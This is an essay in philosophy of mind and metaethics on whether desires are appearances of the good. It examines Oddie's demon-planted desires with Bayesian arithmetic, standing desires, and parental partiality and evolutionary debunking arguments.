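On Shaw's account, the function of a biological trait is what it did in the past that explains why it still exists. Hearts are for pumping blood because our ancestors' hearts helped them survive by pumping it. Similarly, the mechanisms that produce our desires exist because they led our ancestors to do things like eat, drink and run away. These mechanisms give a person lasting desires, such as a sweet tooth, and a sweet tooth causes particular episodes of wanting something sweet.

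Shaw describes someone who notices a punnet of red, plump strawberries while walking through a market. Her attention keeps returning to their plumpness and colour, and she feels an impulse to treat these features as reasons to eat them, though she needn't think that they *are* reasons. Shaw assumes that people really do have reasons, based on their own interests, to eat and drink. It follows that the whole system of basic desires is a skill at responding to some of the reasons we have. Each episode of wanting exercises that skill, but it can still be mistaken, just as a skilled archer can miss a shot.

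Shaw can use this to explain what "presenting as good" means. Perceptions present things as true because their function is to represent the world correctly, and desires present things as worth pursuing because their function is to get us to want what really is worth pursuing. Neither kind of presentation requires concepts.

The account also seems to allow for mistakes. A dog might lap up antifreeze from a garage floor because it tastes sweet. Wanting sweet things served the dog's ancestors well, since sweetness in their surroundings usually meant sugar. The same mechanism, working as it always has, makes the dog want poison. This looks a lot like the Müller-Lyer illusion, which also comes from a process that usually gets things right.

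But a trait can fail at its function without misrepresenting anything. A dog with a fever may shiver in a warm room. Shivering is for keeping warm, which the dog doesn't need to do, but nobody would say the shivering misrepresents the temperature. Shaw's comparison with perception doesn't remove the difficulty, because the function of perception is to *represent* correctly, which already implies that perceptions represent. The function of desire, as Shaw describes it, is to motivate animals to do what is good for them, and a well-designed impulse could do that without representing anything.

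The strawberry example helps close the gap, because the shopper's desire affects what she notices and what she counts as a reason, while shivering affects neither. The example helps less with a rat, which may notice things but probably doesn't weigh reasons.

Boswell says, though he isn't writing about Shaw, that an action is done under the guise of the good only if the good guides the agent through her awareness of it. Otherwise, the good guides her blindly, as the bottom of a bowl guides a marble. He raises the point against Amir Saemi, who seems to hold that acting under the guise of the good is a matter of having the good as one's formal aim. It also applies to functions. Natural selection could have steered cats towards fish without fish ever seeming good to a cat, and whether selection steers anyone towards what is really good is a further question. So a function might settle *what*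 an appearance represents once an animal has one, but it can't show that the animal has an appearance.

### The sleeper

A person who is asleep and not dreaming may still want to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't stop wanting this when she falls asleep and start again when she wakes up. Philosophers call this a *standing* desire, as opposed to an *occurrent* desire, which is a conscious episode of wanting.

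Döring and Eker illustrate the difference with a man who passes a woman and her two daughters on his way home from work. They remind him of his nieces, who live abroad, and he suddenly longs to be with them. By the time he starts wondering how long the flight would take, the longing is over, but he still wants to see his nieces. An occurrent desire can also arise without a standing desire. A woman who has always hated perfume might smell one on a colleague and feel a strong desire to wear it, and that desire may or may not last.

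Döring and Eker argue that the value appearance thesis can at best be true of occurrent desires. Nothing seems good to someone in a dreamless sleep, just as no stick looks bent to her. Limiting the thesis to occurrent desires would be a serious loss, because we do most things intentionally without first having an episode of wanting. A man who takes the stairs every morning because he wants to stay healthy doesn't usually feel a longing for health before he starts climbing.

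Gregory's view can explain how sleeping people have desires, since people keep their beliefs when they fall asleep. If wanting a long life is believing that one has reason to pursue it, a person can want a long life while asleep, and she can be right or wrong about having that reason.

A natural reply is that a standing desire is a *disposition* to have appearances. The sleeper wants a long life because a long life would seem good to her if she were awake and thinking about it. Shaw describes a sweet tooth in much this way, as a disposition to have episodes of wanting something sweet under the right conditions. Friedrich says something similar about felt needs. He points out that a person can be afraid of death while asleep, and nobody concludes that fear has no characteristic feeling. He leaves open whether someone with a desire must sometimes have the experience, must be disposed to have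 it in suitable circumstances, or need only be able to have it in principle.

Döring and Eker answer with the case of Thomas, who for a while wants to go to the kitchen. Suppose that throughout this time he is disposed to have going to the kitchen seem good to him. If the disposition never shows itself during that time, he will have wanted to go to the kitchen without its ever seeming good to him. They take the idea that desires involve evaluations to imply that whenever a person wants something, she is evaluating it positively *at that time*. So they think the reply abandons the view it was meant to defend.

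Whether it does depends on whether a defender has to accept that implication. We say that a comedian is funny even while she is asleep, because of what she does when she is awake. Similarly, one could hold that, in the basic case, to want something is for it to seem good to you, and that we say the sleeper wants a long life because of how it seems to her at other times. This is a fairly small retreat from the claim that every desire is an appearance. It still excludes Quinn's Radioman, who is never disposed to have a playing radio seem good to him.

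A harder case is someone who acts on a desire for years without ever feeling its appeal. Maria Alvarez argues in another chapter of Lauria and Deonna's volume that a desire can't stay completely hidden. We wouldn't say that a person wanted a holiday if she never thought about holidays, looked forward to one or considered taking one. But Alvarez thinks a desire can show itself in action as well as in feeling. A man might pay into a pension every month because, he says, he wants a comfortable old age, although he never feels any appeal when he pictures it. Döring and Eker can say that he wants it, because he has the rich dispositional profile. Someone who thinks that desires are appearances, or dispositions to have them, has to say that he only believes it would be wise to save. People who know him might reasonably disagree about which description is right.

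The reply also makes it harder to say when a desire is accurate. A disposition isn't an appearance, so the sleeper's desire can be accurate only indirectly, if the appearances she is disposed to have would be accurate. But those appearances may conflict. A long life may seem wonderful to her on a spring morning and hardly worth the trouble on a wet Monday. The two appearances can't both be right about *how* good a long life is, so if they come from the same standing desire, we need some way to decide which one determines whether that desire is accurate.

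### Wanting what one already has

Döring and Eker also accept the "death of desire". They think nobody can desire what she already takes to be the case, although she can want it to continue. This conflicts with the claim that every appearance of the good is a desire. As Oddie points out, it doesn't strictly conflict with the reverse claim that every desire is such an appearance. But someone who makes only this second claim still has to explain why the desire ends when the appearance doesn't.

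Oddie explains that what ends is a *prospective desire*, a preference combined with uncertainty about whether the thing is or will be so. Suppose a woman campaigns for president and wins. She no longer wants to *become* president, because the uncertainty is gone. But she still prefers being president to not being president, and that is why she feels satisfied. If her preference had vanished with her uncertainty, victory would probably have been a disappointment. Oddie also mentions a haiku in which Basho, already in Kyoto, hears a cuckoo and longs for Kyoto. Oddie admits that the poem may be striking because we don't expect people to long for the place where they are.

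For Oddie, to prefer something is for it to appear better than its absence. But Héloïse kept her preference for God's existence throughout, presumably even while she slept. So a preference can't always be a conscious appearance either. Oddie's account of people who already have what they want needs something like the comedian reply to the problem of the sleeping person.

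## The woman whose desire was planted: how learning a desire's origin can debunk it

Graham Oddie thinks a desire can mislead a person as a visual illusion does. To show how, he adds a demon to Quinn's story about radios in his chapter in Lauria and Deonna's volume. The demon puts a chip in Radioman's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach. Radioman doesn't like the noise and would be just as happy if radios didn't exist, but he can't stop himself, just as someone with a social anxiety disorder can't stop blushing.

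Oddie then introduces Radiowoman, who does all the same things as Radioman, but it seems good to her that a radio should be on. The prospect attracts her, and she feels satisfied when she hears the sound. Suppose the demon caused this too, by making radios seem good to her. Unlike Radioman, she has an answer if someone asks why she keeps crossing the room.

Then she finds out about the demon. Oddie thinks she now knows that her desires about radios aren't reliable signs of what is good. Those desires give her no reason to turn on a radio, just as the look of the Müller-Lyer lines gives someone who knows about the illusion no reason to think the lines are unequal.

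### Desires as evidence

Learning the origin of Radiowoman's desire can debunk it only if the desire was evidence about value in the first place. Oddie argues that desires are such evidence because we need some and have few other sources. Some principles about value are purely formal, such as the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. But nihilists, who think that nothing is better than anything else, never violate this principle, so it can't show that they are wrong. To show that, we need evidence about particular things, such as evidence that pleasure is better than pain.

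We can't justify a belief with more beliefs alone, since we can always ask what supports them. With colours, the questions can stop when someone says the rose looks pink to her. The look may be misleading, but it isn't another belief, so she doesn't need evidence for it. Oddie thinks that a thing's seeming good can play the same part in our knowledge of value. Desires are suitable for this role because we have many of them and can desire something without believing it is good. He admits the argument isn't decisive, since some emotions would also be suitable.

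In a review of Oddie's 2005 book, Chappell describes a further consideration, which is that "It's good, but I have no desire for it" sounds odder than "It's good, but he has no desire for it". Oddie's explanation is that people who call something good are usually relying on their own experience of it as good, which he takes to be a desire. The first remark makes sense if the speaker is relying on something else, such as a friend's recommendation.

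The idea that desire is a source of knowledge is much older than Oddie. Boone (2025), in *Desire as a Way of Knowing What Is Good*, points out that John Stuart Mill compared desire with the senses when he asked how we know the first principles of morality. Critics have long objected that people can desire things that aren't worth desiring. This is a good objection to the claim that desiring a thing proves it is worth desiring, but it is much weaker against the claim that desire is evidence. Things can also look red when they aren't, yet looking red is still evidence of being red.

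### The evidence in numbers

Suppose Radiowoman comes across a thousand unfamiliar things, half of which are good. Before the demon interferes, she comes to want 80% of the good ones and 20% of the others, which makes 400 good things and 100 that aren't good. If all we know about something is that she wants it, the probability that it is good is 400 out of 500, or 0.8. If we didn't know whether she wanted it, the probability would be 0.5.

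The same calculation can be written as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If G means that a thing is good, D means that she wants it, and the vertical bar means "given", then:

P(G | D) = P(D | G) × P(G) / [P(D | G) × P(G) + P(D | not G) × P(not G)]

= (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

Now suppose the demon makes her want all thousand things, 500 of which are good. The probability that something she wants is good is then 0.5, the same as it would be without her desire as evidence.

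She may only suspect that there is a demon. Suppose that, for each thing, there is a 90% chance that he makes her want it, whether or not it is good. Then he plants desires for 450 good things and 450 others. Of the remaining hundred things, she comes to want 40 good ones and 10 others in the ordinary way. She therefore wants 950 things, of which 490 are good. The probability that a thing she wants is good is about 0.52, so her desire is still evidence that it is good, but very weak evidence.

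She has less reason to doubt her desires if they are less likely to have been planted. If the chance of planting is 10%, the probability that something she wants is good is still about 0.75, and at 50% it is 0.6. So a vague worry that something might have interfered with her desires isn't enough to debunk them.

The answer depends slightly on how she arrives at the 90%. In the example, it is the chance of planting *before* we take into account whether she has the desire. If she already knows that she wants radios to be on, and is then told that 90% of such desires are planted, the answer is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.53.

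Planting also affects how much we can learn from agreement. If two people form their desires independently, each with Radiowoman's original accuracy, and both want the same thing, the probability that it is good rises to about 0.94. If one demon gave both of them the desire without regard to whether the thing was good, the probability stays at 0.5, no matter how many people share the planted desire.

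### The argument, premise by premise

Radiowoman's reasoning, once she learns about the demon, can be set out like this:

1. Radios seem good to her because a demon made them seem so.
2. The demon would have made them seem good whether or not they were.
3. If a cause would have made something seem good whether or not it was, its seeming good for that reason is no evidence that it is good.
4. So, now that she knows this, her desire is no evidence that it is good for radios to be on, and it gives her no reason to turn them on.

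The first premise is about what actually caused the desire. Suppose that Radiowoman had come to like radios in the ordinary way, and the demon was only waiting to step in if she didn't. She would have wanted radios to be on either way. But if she learns that he never stepped in, her desire is still evidence, and the probability stays at 0.8. A debunker therefore has to show that the demon produced her desire, not just that she would have had it anyway.

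The second premise is about what the demon was responding to. Suppose a wise aunt with the same powers plants desires for 95% of good things and only 5% of others. A woman who found out might be furious at the interference, but she would have better evidence than most of us about what is good, since a planted desire would raise the probability that its object is good to 0.95. So a desire isn't debunked just because somebody else planted it. Objecting to the manipulation is different from doubting the evidence, though people often do both at once.

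Oddie's theory of value explains what is missing in the demon's case. According to Chappell, Oddie holds that values affect us causally, and that this is how we come to know about them. If so, in an ordinary accurate desire, the goodness of a thing helps to make it seem good. The demon replaces that cause with one that has nothing to do with goodness. But many philosophers who believe in objective values doubt that goodness causes anything. They need another account of the connection between our desires and the good, or the debunker's complaint may apply to all our desires.

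The phrase "whether or not they were" also causes a difficulty, because basic truths about value seem to be necessary, which means they couldn't have been otherwise. If pain is bad in itself, it seems to be bad in itself in every possible situation. And if it isn't good in itself for a radio to be on, it may make little sense to ask what the demon would have done if it were.

Arithmetic suggests a way around this problem. Suppose that a calculator displays 56 as the answer to 7 × 8, and its owner then learns that it displays random numbers. The answer couldn't have been anything other than 56, but the display gives her no reason to believe it, because the calculator has no tendency to display correct answers. The demon's choice of radios likewise had nothing to do with whether radios were good. Probabilities can also express this lack of connection, because a person can be unsure about a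 necessary truth, as most people are about the answer to a long multiplication.

The third premise seems hard to deny once we understand the second in this way, but the conclusion's step from evidence to action needs more care. Radiowoman feels satisfied when a radio comes on. If the feeling is pleasant, and pleasure is good, she still has a reason to turn on radios, because the pleasure is real whoever arranged it. That reason doesn't depend on whether it is good for a radio to be on. A bath would serve it just as well, if she enjoyed baths as much. So the argument removes only the support her desire gave to having the radio on *for its own sake*.

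### Losing support without being refuted

Learning about the demon returns the probability that radios are good to what it was before she had the desire. It doesn't show that they are bad, or even that they aren't good. The starting probability in the example was 0.5, but most of us would start much lower with radios. If Radiowoman had first thought there was a 5% chance that it was good in itself for a radio to be on, her desire would have raised this to about 17%, and the discovery would return it to 5%.

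A more spiteful demon could give her evidence *against* radios. If he planted desires for 80% of the things that weren't good and only 20% of those that were, then wanting something would lower the probability that it was good from 0.5 to 0.2. Oddie calls the demon in his story malevolent, but nothing suggests that the demon chose radios because they were worthless.

Oddie calls Radiowoman's desires "systematic illusions of goodness", but she has discovered only that they were planted, and a planted desire could be accurate by luck. The demon might have made a lonely woman want company, which would do her a great deal of good. Her desire would be accurate, but learning its origin would still remove the support it gave her for believing that company is good. She could easily find other support, for instance by spending an evening with friends. By calling the radio desires illusions, Oddie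 also assumes that it isn't good for the radios to be on.

He makes this assumption explicit when he considers Radiowoman before she finds out about the demon. He says that her desire is defective even then, and that its inaccuracy may stop it from giving her reasons. But she still differs from someone who knows about the demon and carries on regardless, because her mistake is a sensible one, like that of the man who drinks petrol from a glass he believes contains gin.

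The comparison with the Müller-Lyer lines isn't perfect either. People usually learn about the illusion by measuring the lines, which shows them both that the lines are equal and that their look is unreliable. Radiowoman can't measure whether radios are good. She can only check by relying on how other things seem to her, such as how a silent room seems, or whether it seems to matter that a radio is on in an empty house. This is a reasonable way to check one suspicious desire, but it wouldn't help if the demon had planted those other appearances too.

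### Why the desire may stay

A playing radio may still seem good to Radiowoman after she learns about the demon. If her desire is an appearance of the good, this needn't be irrational, as long as she no longer relies on that appearance.

Learning a desire's origin may debunk the desire without doing much to weaken it. If McCormack is right that evidence changes our desires by changing how we picture the things we want, a desire will often persist after we discover its origin. A woman who learns that she wants coffee only because of a clever advertisement will probably imagine the same warmth and taste as before, because she has learned nothing new about the coffee itself.

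Gregory can point to cases where learning a desire's origin does end it. A man who learns that he wanted an expensive watch only because his brother-in-law had one may find that the watch no longer appeals to him. But he may also now picture the watch as a way of competing with his brother-in-law, so it is hard to tell whether he has given up a belief or come to see the watch differently.

A debunked desire that stays can also be a nuisance, and its owner may have good reason to do something about it. Radiowoman might turn on a radio just to stop the desire from bothering her, as one scratches an insect bite. She wouldn't be treating the desire as evidence.

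### Unreliable perceptions, or none at all

Stampe, who also held that desire is a kind of perception, might not describe Radiowoman as Oddie does. Oddie reports that for Stampe, desires count as perceptions only if they are at least fairly reliable signs of what is good. Similarly, someone reading a gauge whose needle moves at random doesn't perceive the temperature, even badly. Oddie thinks a desire that fails to track the good can still present its object as good, in which case the desire is an illusion.

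If the condition applies to desires in general, the two may agree about Radiowoman. Most of her desires are presumably fine, and Stampe could say that her way of perceiving value is usually reliable but has gone wrong about radios. They differ much more clearly if the demon has planted *all* her desires. Her desires are then no longer reliable, so on Stampe's condition they aren't perceptions of the good. But he also holds that desires are perceptions of the good, so it seems to follow that she doesn't want anything.

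That is hard to accept, since she may feel just as she did before and still be planning her weekend. Oddie can say that she wants many things but that her desires give her a thoroughly unreliable picture of what is good, which seems a better description of this case. Still, Stampe's condition helps to explain why a desire should have any authority. A person can reasonably trust her eyes without first testing them, but this would be puzzling if being usually accurate had nothing to do with what eyes are.

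The condition also limits what a debunker can show. If he proves that all our desires are unreliable, then on Stampe's view he has shown that they were never appearances of the good, not that they are false ones. Milona and Schroeder have a similar worry about calling a whole class of states systematically mistaken, since mistakes on that scale suggest that we have misunderstood what the states represent. Oddie has to explain why the planted desires still represent goodness. He could reply that they inherit this from the desires the woman had before the demon arrived, but that wouldn't work for someone whose desires the demon had planted from birth.

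McCormack (2022) gives a third description in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*. His example is Ruth, a passenger whose legs ache on a long flight. She wants to stretch them and is confident that relief is a reason to do so. McCormack thinks she is entitled to more confidence than a merely probable sign would give her, so he divides desires into two kinds. Some are an *awareness of value*, which guarantees that there is a reason to act, while others are an *illusion of value*, which only seems to. Both come from the same capacity to tell what is valuable, which works well in the first case and badly in the second.

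On this account, if Radiowoman's desire was an illusion, she only seemed to have a guarantee, so the discovery doesn't take one away. That fits how people often talk about being deceived, but it makes Ruth's position puzzling. If Radiowoman's planted desire could feel exactly like an awareness of value, it is unclear how Ruth can know by reflection alone that her own desire really is one. McCormack answers that Ruth can know this only in favourable circumstances, and that the possibility of error doesn't prevent her from knowing it then. That may be right, but a 90% chance of a demon is surely not favourable. Someone who faces it should be cautious even about a genuine awareness of value, so in practice McCormack and Oddie would give her the same advice.

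### If wanting something makes it good

The argument so far assumes that the demon can change what Radiowoman wants without changing what is good. Oddie's theory of desire doesn't require this. He says it is compatible with *value idealism*, on which facts about value depend entirely on desires. On a simple version of idealism, whatever she wants is good because she wants it, so when the demon gives her a new desire, he also makes the thing she now wants good. The probability that she wants something is then 1 if it is good and 0 if it isn't, so the probability that a thing she wants is good is 1, with or without the demon.

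Some philosophers accept something like this about a person's welfare, or what is good *for* her. On one such theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she actually wants. Critics object that artificially aroused desires are defective and that satisfying them may do a person no good. In *The problem of defective desires*, Heathwood (2005) defends the theory by arguing that such desires either aren't defective or are defective in a way the theory allows for. For example, a planted desire could be bad for Radiowoman on the whole if it left her too little time for the other things she wants, but the same would be true if she had acquired the desire on her own.

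A similar theory holds that people have reasons to act because of what they want. McCormack objects that, on the simplest version, a person could never be wrong in thinking that a basic desire gives her at least some reason to act. If Ruth had a baffling desire to drink a can of paint, this version implies that she would have a reason to drink it. Mark Schroeder accepts this kind of result. He thinks we even have a reason to eat our cars, since they contain iron, though it is about as weak as a reason can be. He would presumably say that Radiowoman still has some reason to turn on radios after she finds out about the demon.

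Other versions count only the desires that a person would have in better conditions, for instance if she had thought carefully or if her desires fitted her values. On these versions the discovery can matter, but in a different way. Suppose a desire counts if it would survive full knowledge of where it came from. Radiowoman now has that knowledge, so if radios still attract her, her desire can give her a reason because it has survived. For Oddie, by contrast, the surviving desire is like the lines that go on looking unequal.

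That seems too generous to stubborn desires. A defender could add a requirement, such as that the desire fit Radiowoman's values, but McCormack suspects that one can always adjust the example. The demon could make radios attractive to her and also make her value devotion to them.

### If nothing is good, or goodness depends on reasoning

If nihilists are right, the probability that radios are good is zero, and no desire can raise it. Radiowoman's desire would then be inaccurate whether the demon planted it or she acquired it in an ordinary way. Oddie allows that, if nihilism is true, desires might give only the illusion of reasons. But a debunking argument doesn't establish nihilism. If the demon had planted everyone's desires, and we had no other evidence about value, we would have no evidence either way about whether anything was good.

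Tenenbaum's theory makes the outcome harder to predict. As Setiya explains in his review of Tenenbaum's book, a person's general conception of the good is correct if she has formed it in line with the principles of practical reasoning. So the test for a planted desire is whether someone reasoning well could give it a place in her conception of the good, not whether it matches an independent fact about radios.

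Probably she couldn't in this case. Tenenbaum regards desires as mere appearances partly because we ought to assess them on reflection, and a sensible person who knew what the demon had done would surely set this one aside. A chemist does the same with readings from a tampered instrument, and she can explain that the readings no longer depend on what is in the flask. But Tenenbaum would have to find his explanation in the rules of good practical reasoning. In his handbook chapter, *The Guise of the Good*, he says that on the version of the thesis that puts goodness in the attitude, the soundness of such reasoning isn't a matter of preserving truth. The calculation with a thousand things would then be at best an analogy, since it treats a desire as evidence for a belief.

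On this theory, a planted desire might also survive the discovery of its origin. Tenenbaum allows two people to have different conceptions of the good that are both correct, because some practical inferences permit a conclusion without requiring it. A desire can then help to make its object good. Suppose the demon made a woman prefer pistachio ice cream to vanilla. Good reasoning permits people to follow their tastes in ice cream, so she could learn where hers came from and keep ordering pistachio. Most of us would think she was right to. Oddie could agree by saying that she enjoys pistachio more, but Tenenbaum doesn't need to appeal to a good that is independent of her desire.

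### The man with the chip

Suppose Radioman also learns about the demon. He may be relieved, since he has never understood why he kept turning on radios, and he may ask a surgeon to remove the chip. But he doesn't lose any support for thinking that radios are good. He never had any, because radios never seemed good to him.

One might object that the calculation doesn't involve appearances. It would work equally well for a disposition that was more common when its object was good. A gardener who sees a seedling leaning towards the window may take this as a sign that more light would be good for it. If she then notices that a child has tied it to the window latch, she loses that evidence, just as Radiowoman does, even though nothing seems good to a seedling.

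This is right, but the evidence was the gardener's, and she had it because she believed that seedlings tend to lean towards what they need. The seedling hasn't lost anything. Radioman could reason in a similar way if he noticed that he kept turning on radios and inferred that this served some good purpose, since what he does usually does. Learning about the chip would undercut that inference, but he would have been using his own behaviour as evidence, much as the gardener uses the seedling's.

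Radiowoman didn't have to reason from a pattern in her own behaviour. If Oddie is right, the fact that something seems good to her is already evidence that it is good, even if she has never wondered how reliable her desires are. A philosopher who thinks that appearances support beliefs only when we have independent grounds for trusting them will see less difference between her and a Radioman who observes his own behaviour. But even on that view, she has an experience that can be wrong about radios, and he doesn't.

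## A parent's preference for her own child: perspective, illusion or evolution

Radiowoman's demon is imaginary, but biologists can explain the real cause of a powerful desire that most parents have. A mother wants her own daughter to do well much more than she wants a stranger's daughter to do well. Graham Oddie gives an example in *Thinking Globally, Acting Locally* (2014). Your daughter and a stranger are in exactly the same extreme pain, and there is only one dose of morphine.

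Suppose that pain is equally bad whoever feels it. If your daughter and a stranger are in equal pain and there is only one dose of morphine, it would be just as good for the stranger to get it as for your daughter. But you want your daughter to get it, and if wanting one thing more than another means that it seems better to you, then this outcome seems better to you. The stranger's mother would have the opposite preference. Apparently you are both mistaken, yet few people would say that either of you was wrong about anything. Philosophers call this the problem of partiality.

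Oddie considers whether values might leave people some latitude, using a model from Wlodek Rabinowicz that allows more than one permissible ranking of outcomes. One outcome is better than another only if it is higher in every permissible ranking. If a marsh is above a prairie in some rankings and below it in others, the two are "on a par", and people may prefer either. Clearing a little pollution out of the marsh would make it better than the prairie if the two were exactly equal, but may not if they are only on a par. The two pains, however, are exactly equal, so they are level in every permissible ranking, and on this model you should be content to toss a coin to decide who gets the morphine.

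### Near and far

Oddie prefers to extend the comparison with perception. Suppose Dom and Eric are looking at two objects of the same size, and each is nearer to a different one. The nearer object looks larger to each of them, but neither is misperceiving anything. If desires are appearances of value, they should also depend on where a person stands. Your daughter is close to you in "value space" and the stranger is far away, so it is fitting for her pain to seem worse to you. You needn't believe that it is worse, and you should still care about the stranger's.

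Oddie had already suggested this in his 2005 book. Chappell finds the idea promising because it lets the same things be good from everyone's point of view even though people's desires differ.

Oddie extends the idea beyond ties. If closeness can affect your preference between two equal pains, it would be strange if it lost all its influence as soon as the stranger's pain became very slightly worse. So a parent might accurately prefer the lesser good, though it is hard to say how much less good it could be. An object twice as far away looks about half as wide, but nobody has a similar rule for value, and Oddie admits that his talk of distance is somewhat metaphorical.

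The metaphor also requires a measure of closeness that doesn't depend on how much we care, just as we can measure how far away a tree is without considering how large it looks. If being close to someone in value space just meant caring about her a lot, closeness couldn't explain why it is fitting to care. A man who cares little about people of other races might also defend his indifference by saying that they are far from him. Oddie mentions deep connections, which a mother has with her daughter and the racist doesn't have with most people of his own race. That seems a good start, but the explanation then rests on the connections rather than on distance, and we still need to know why they make a stronger desire accurate.

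A tree beside the path takes up more of a walker's view than one across the field, but it doesn't usually look bigger, because the walker can also see that it is nearer. When people can't see how far away things are, their eyes can mislead them about size. The sun and the moon look about the same size, though the sun is roughly four hundred times as wide. If a mother's desires showed her that the stranger was merely further away, they might be accurate. But a mother who has to remind herself that the stranger is somebody's daughter too seems to be correcting a mistake, as an astronomer corrects for how small the sun looks.

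Perspective doesn't explain why you may *act* on your preference, either. People normally discount an appearance when they know it comes from where they are standing. Suppose a shopper wants the larger of two pumpkins and knows they are the same size. The nearer one takes up more of her view, but that gives her no reason to buy it. Oddie says that if it is fitting to prefer something, it is also fitting to be more motivated to promote it, and that presumably nobody can fittingly condemn a person for acting on this motivation. But if you may give the morphine to your daughter, there must be some reason beyond perspective, such as your being her parent.

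Oddie also has a solution that doesn't rely on distance. Like Shelly and her Olympic rivals, the two mothers may want the same way of being, having one's own child out of pain. If being that way is good, both desires are accurate.

Oddie tests this with a case in which an asteroid is about to destroy one of two inhabited planets, either yours or a slightly more valuable one where your twin lives. It is fitting for you to want to survive with your family, and for your twin to want the same. It is also fitting for you to prefer that the more valuable planet survive, so your own fitting preferences conflict. Oddie replies that on almost any theory there are values we can't realise together, and that it isn't irrational to accept a tiny loss to the world as a whole for an enormous local gain.

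This solution is less metaphorical, but it makes the mother's desire sound oddly self-concerned. She seems to be thinking about her daughter's pain, not about what her own life would be like if her daughter were comfortable. Oddie could reply that the mother can want a way of being without thinking about herself, much as a runner can want to win a race while thinking only about the finishing line.

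### An illusion worth having

Hazlett (2020), in *The guise of the good and the problem of partiality*, argues that our partial attitudes don't correspond to what is absolutely good, meaning good without qualification and not just good for somebody. His example is the special concern people have for themselves. He proposes that these attitudes are a kind of illusion. On this view, your own toothache only seems worse than someone else's equally painful one.

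Calling the mother's preference an illusion needn't be a criticism of her, since even people with excellent eyesight see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal. An inaccurate attitude can also be the one a person ought to have, as in the case of the demon who demands admiration. A mother with perfectly accurate preferences wouldn't mind whether her own child or someone else got the morphine, and most children would probably be worse off with such a mother.

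The illusion is also limited to the comparison between your daughter's pain and a stranger's. You want your daughter's pain to stop, and it would be good if it did, so this desire may be accurate. We can't tell from the comparison alone where the error lies. Your daughter's pain may seem worse to you than it is, or it may seem as bad as it is while the stranger's seems much less bad than it is. With extreme pain, the second description is more plausible, because it would be odd to tell a mother at the bedside that she was overestimating how bad her child's pain was. If so, partiality is largely a failure to appreciate what happens to strangers, and the way to correct it is to care more about them rather than less about one's children.

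Oddie and Hazlett can agree that you should *believe* the two pains are equally bad. They disagree about whether your preference conflicts with that belief. It does if it presents your daughter's relief as better, but not if it presents her relief only as looking larger from where you stand. The everyday claim that wanting something more is a matter of its seeming better favours Hazlett. Oddie can answer that we also say the nearer object "looks larger", and nobody takes this to be an error.

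### Good, or good for the mother?

Perhaps desires present things as good *for the person who has them*. Your daughter's relief could then be good for you in a way that the stranger's wouldn't be. Tenenbaum, in *Good and Good For*, thinks the guise of the good is ambiguous until its defenders say whether desires present things as simply good or as good for the person who has the desire.

What is good and what is good for someone certainly seem to differ. In one of his examples, a rich young relative whom Paris has never met dies and leaves her a fortune. An impartial observer sees one life lost and nothing gained, since it doesn't matter to the observer who has the money. But Paris's friends can sensibly say that things have turned out well for her. In another example, Teresa gives up a career in music to help the poor and breaks many bones rescuing children from a cave. She has done something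 very good, but it would be grotesque to congratulate her, as she lies in pain, on how well her life is going.

One could say that what is good for Paris is simply the good that occurs in her life. Tenenbaum objects that it should then matter no more to her than good that occurs in the southwest corner of San Antonio. He thinks that there is only one kind of value, and that "good for" describes how it looks from a particular person's point of view:

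Something is good for a person if and only if, because of it, things persistently seem better to her than they otherwise would.

Tenenbaum calls an illusion *malignant* if it lasts and persistently tempts people to believe it. A hiker who mistakes a rock for a sleeping animal stops seeing an animal once she looks properly, so her illusion isn't malignant. Neither is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which lasts but no longer tempts anyone who has measured the lines. By contrast, a football fan may know that boasting can't jinx his team and still feel he had better not boast. Pain is often like this too. Jerzy has dental work without anaesthetic because he thinks it best to save the money for his ailing wife, but in the chair the pain constantly appears to him worse than going without the money.

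A daughter's pain can affect her mother in much the same way. Suppose you agreed to toss a coin for the morphine and the stranger won. You might be sure that the toss was fair, but things would keep seeming terrible to you for as long as your daughter was suffering. So her relief would be good for you in Tenenbaum's sense. You would benefit from it because it persistently seems good to you, not the other way around. This answers the objection that if people desire only what is good for themselves, a mother's love is selfish.

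Tenenbaum thus agrees with Hazlett that some of these appearances are illusions, but he adds that they can actually make things better or worse. Most people think that pain makes the world worse, even if being in pain is partly a matter of things appearing worse than they are. Your anguish at your daughter's bedside would also be bad, so an impartial doctor could count it as a reason to give her the morphine, unless the stranger's mother was in similar anguish in the corridor.

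The definition may cover too much. Things would also look better to a mother who wrongly believed her daughter had recovered, but we might hesitate to call her mistake good for her. Tenenbaum discusses a dying mathematician whose greatest proof contains a major error she hasn't noticed. We pity her for failing, yet it would be cruel to tell her about the error. He suggests we might limit the definition to practical appearances, meaning those about what is worth wanting.

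### Why Street's argument covers desires

It isn't hard to explain why parents have this preference. According to a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection can favour a tendency to help relatives when

r × b > c

Here b is the gain to the relative's reproduction, c is the loss to the helper's, and r is how closely the two are related. The value of r is one half for a child, one eighth for a first cousin and about zero for a stranger. Adoptive parents love their children just as much, presumably because selection produced a tendency to become attached to the children people raise, who in the past were mostly their own. The rule has no term for how good it would be for anyone to be helped.

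In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses evolutionary explanations of our value judgements to argue against the view that some truths about value are independent of all our evaluative attitudes. One of her examples is the widespread judgement that we have greater obligations to our own children than to complete strangers. People could have made the opposite judgement, but creatures who did would have left few descendants.

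Street thinks that selection acted on tendencies to experience things as "called for", which are simpler than judgements and later shaped them. A bird may feel a pull towards feeding its chicks, and a chimpanzee may experience a threat to its offspring as demanding a response. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often have experienced killing other men's children as called for. Street doesn't think that selection acted on judgements directly, because whether people accept a particular judgement probably depends more on culture or upbringing than on their genes.

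She includes desires among our evaluative attitudes, along with approval, judgements and these simpler tendencies. She can say that values are independent of our desires even if desires are bare dispositions, and bare dispositions could also distort our *judgements* about value. But she can say that a desire itself has been led away from the truth only if desires represent something as being so, as they do on the appearance view. If it seems to a mother that her daughter's relief would be better than the stranger's, selection may have made it seem so whether or not it is true.

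Street compares evaluative judgements to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, since both connect a situation with a useful response. If parental love were only a reflex, learning about its evolution would no more undercut it than learning about the chip undercuts Radioman's urge. But Street says that evaluative judgements make the connection through an *experience* of the response as called for. Even that experience may not be open to debunking, because Friedrich's felt needs also present things as having to come about, and he thinks they can't be true or false. So Street's argument applies to desires themselves only if the experience of something as called for can be mistaken.

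### What selection explains and what it leaves open

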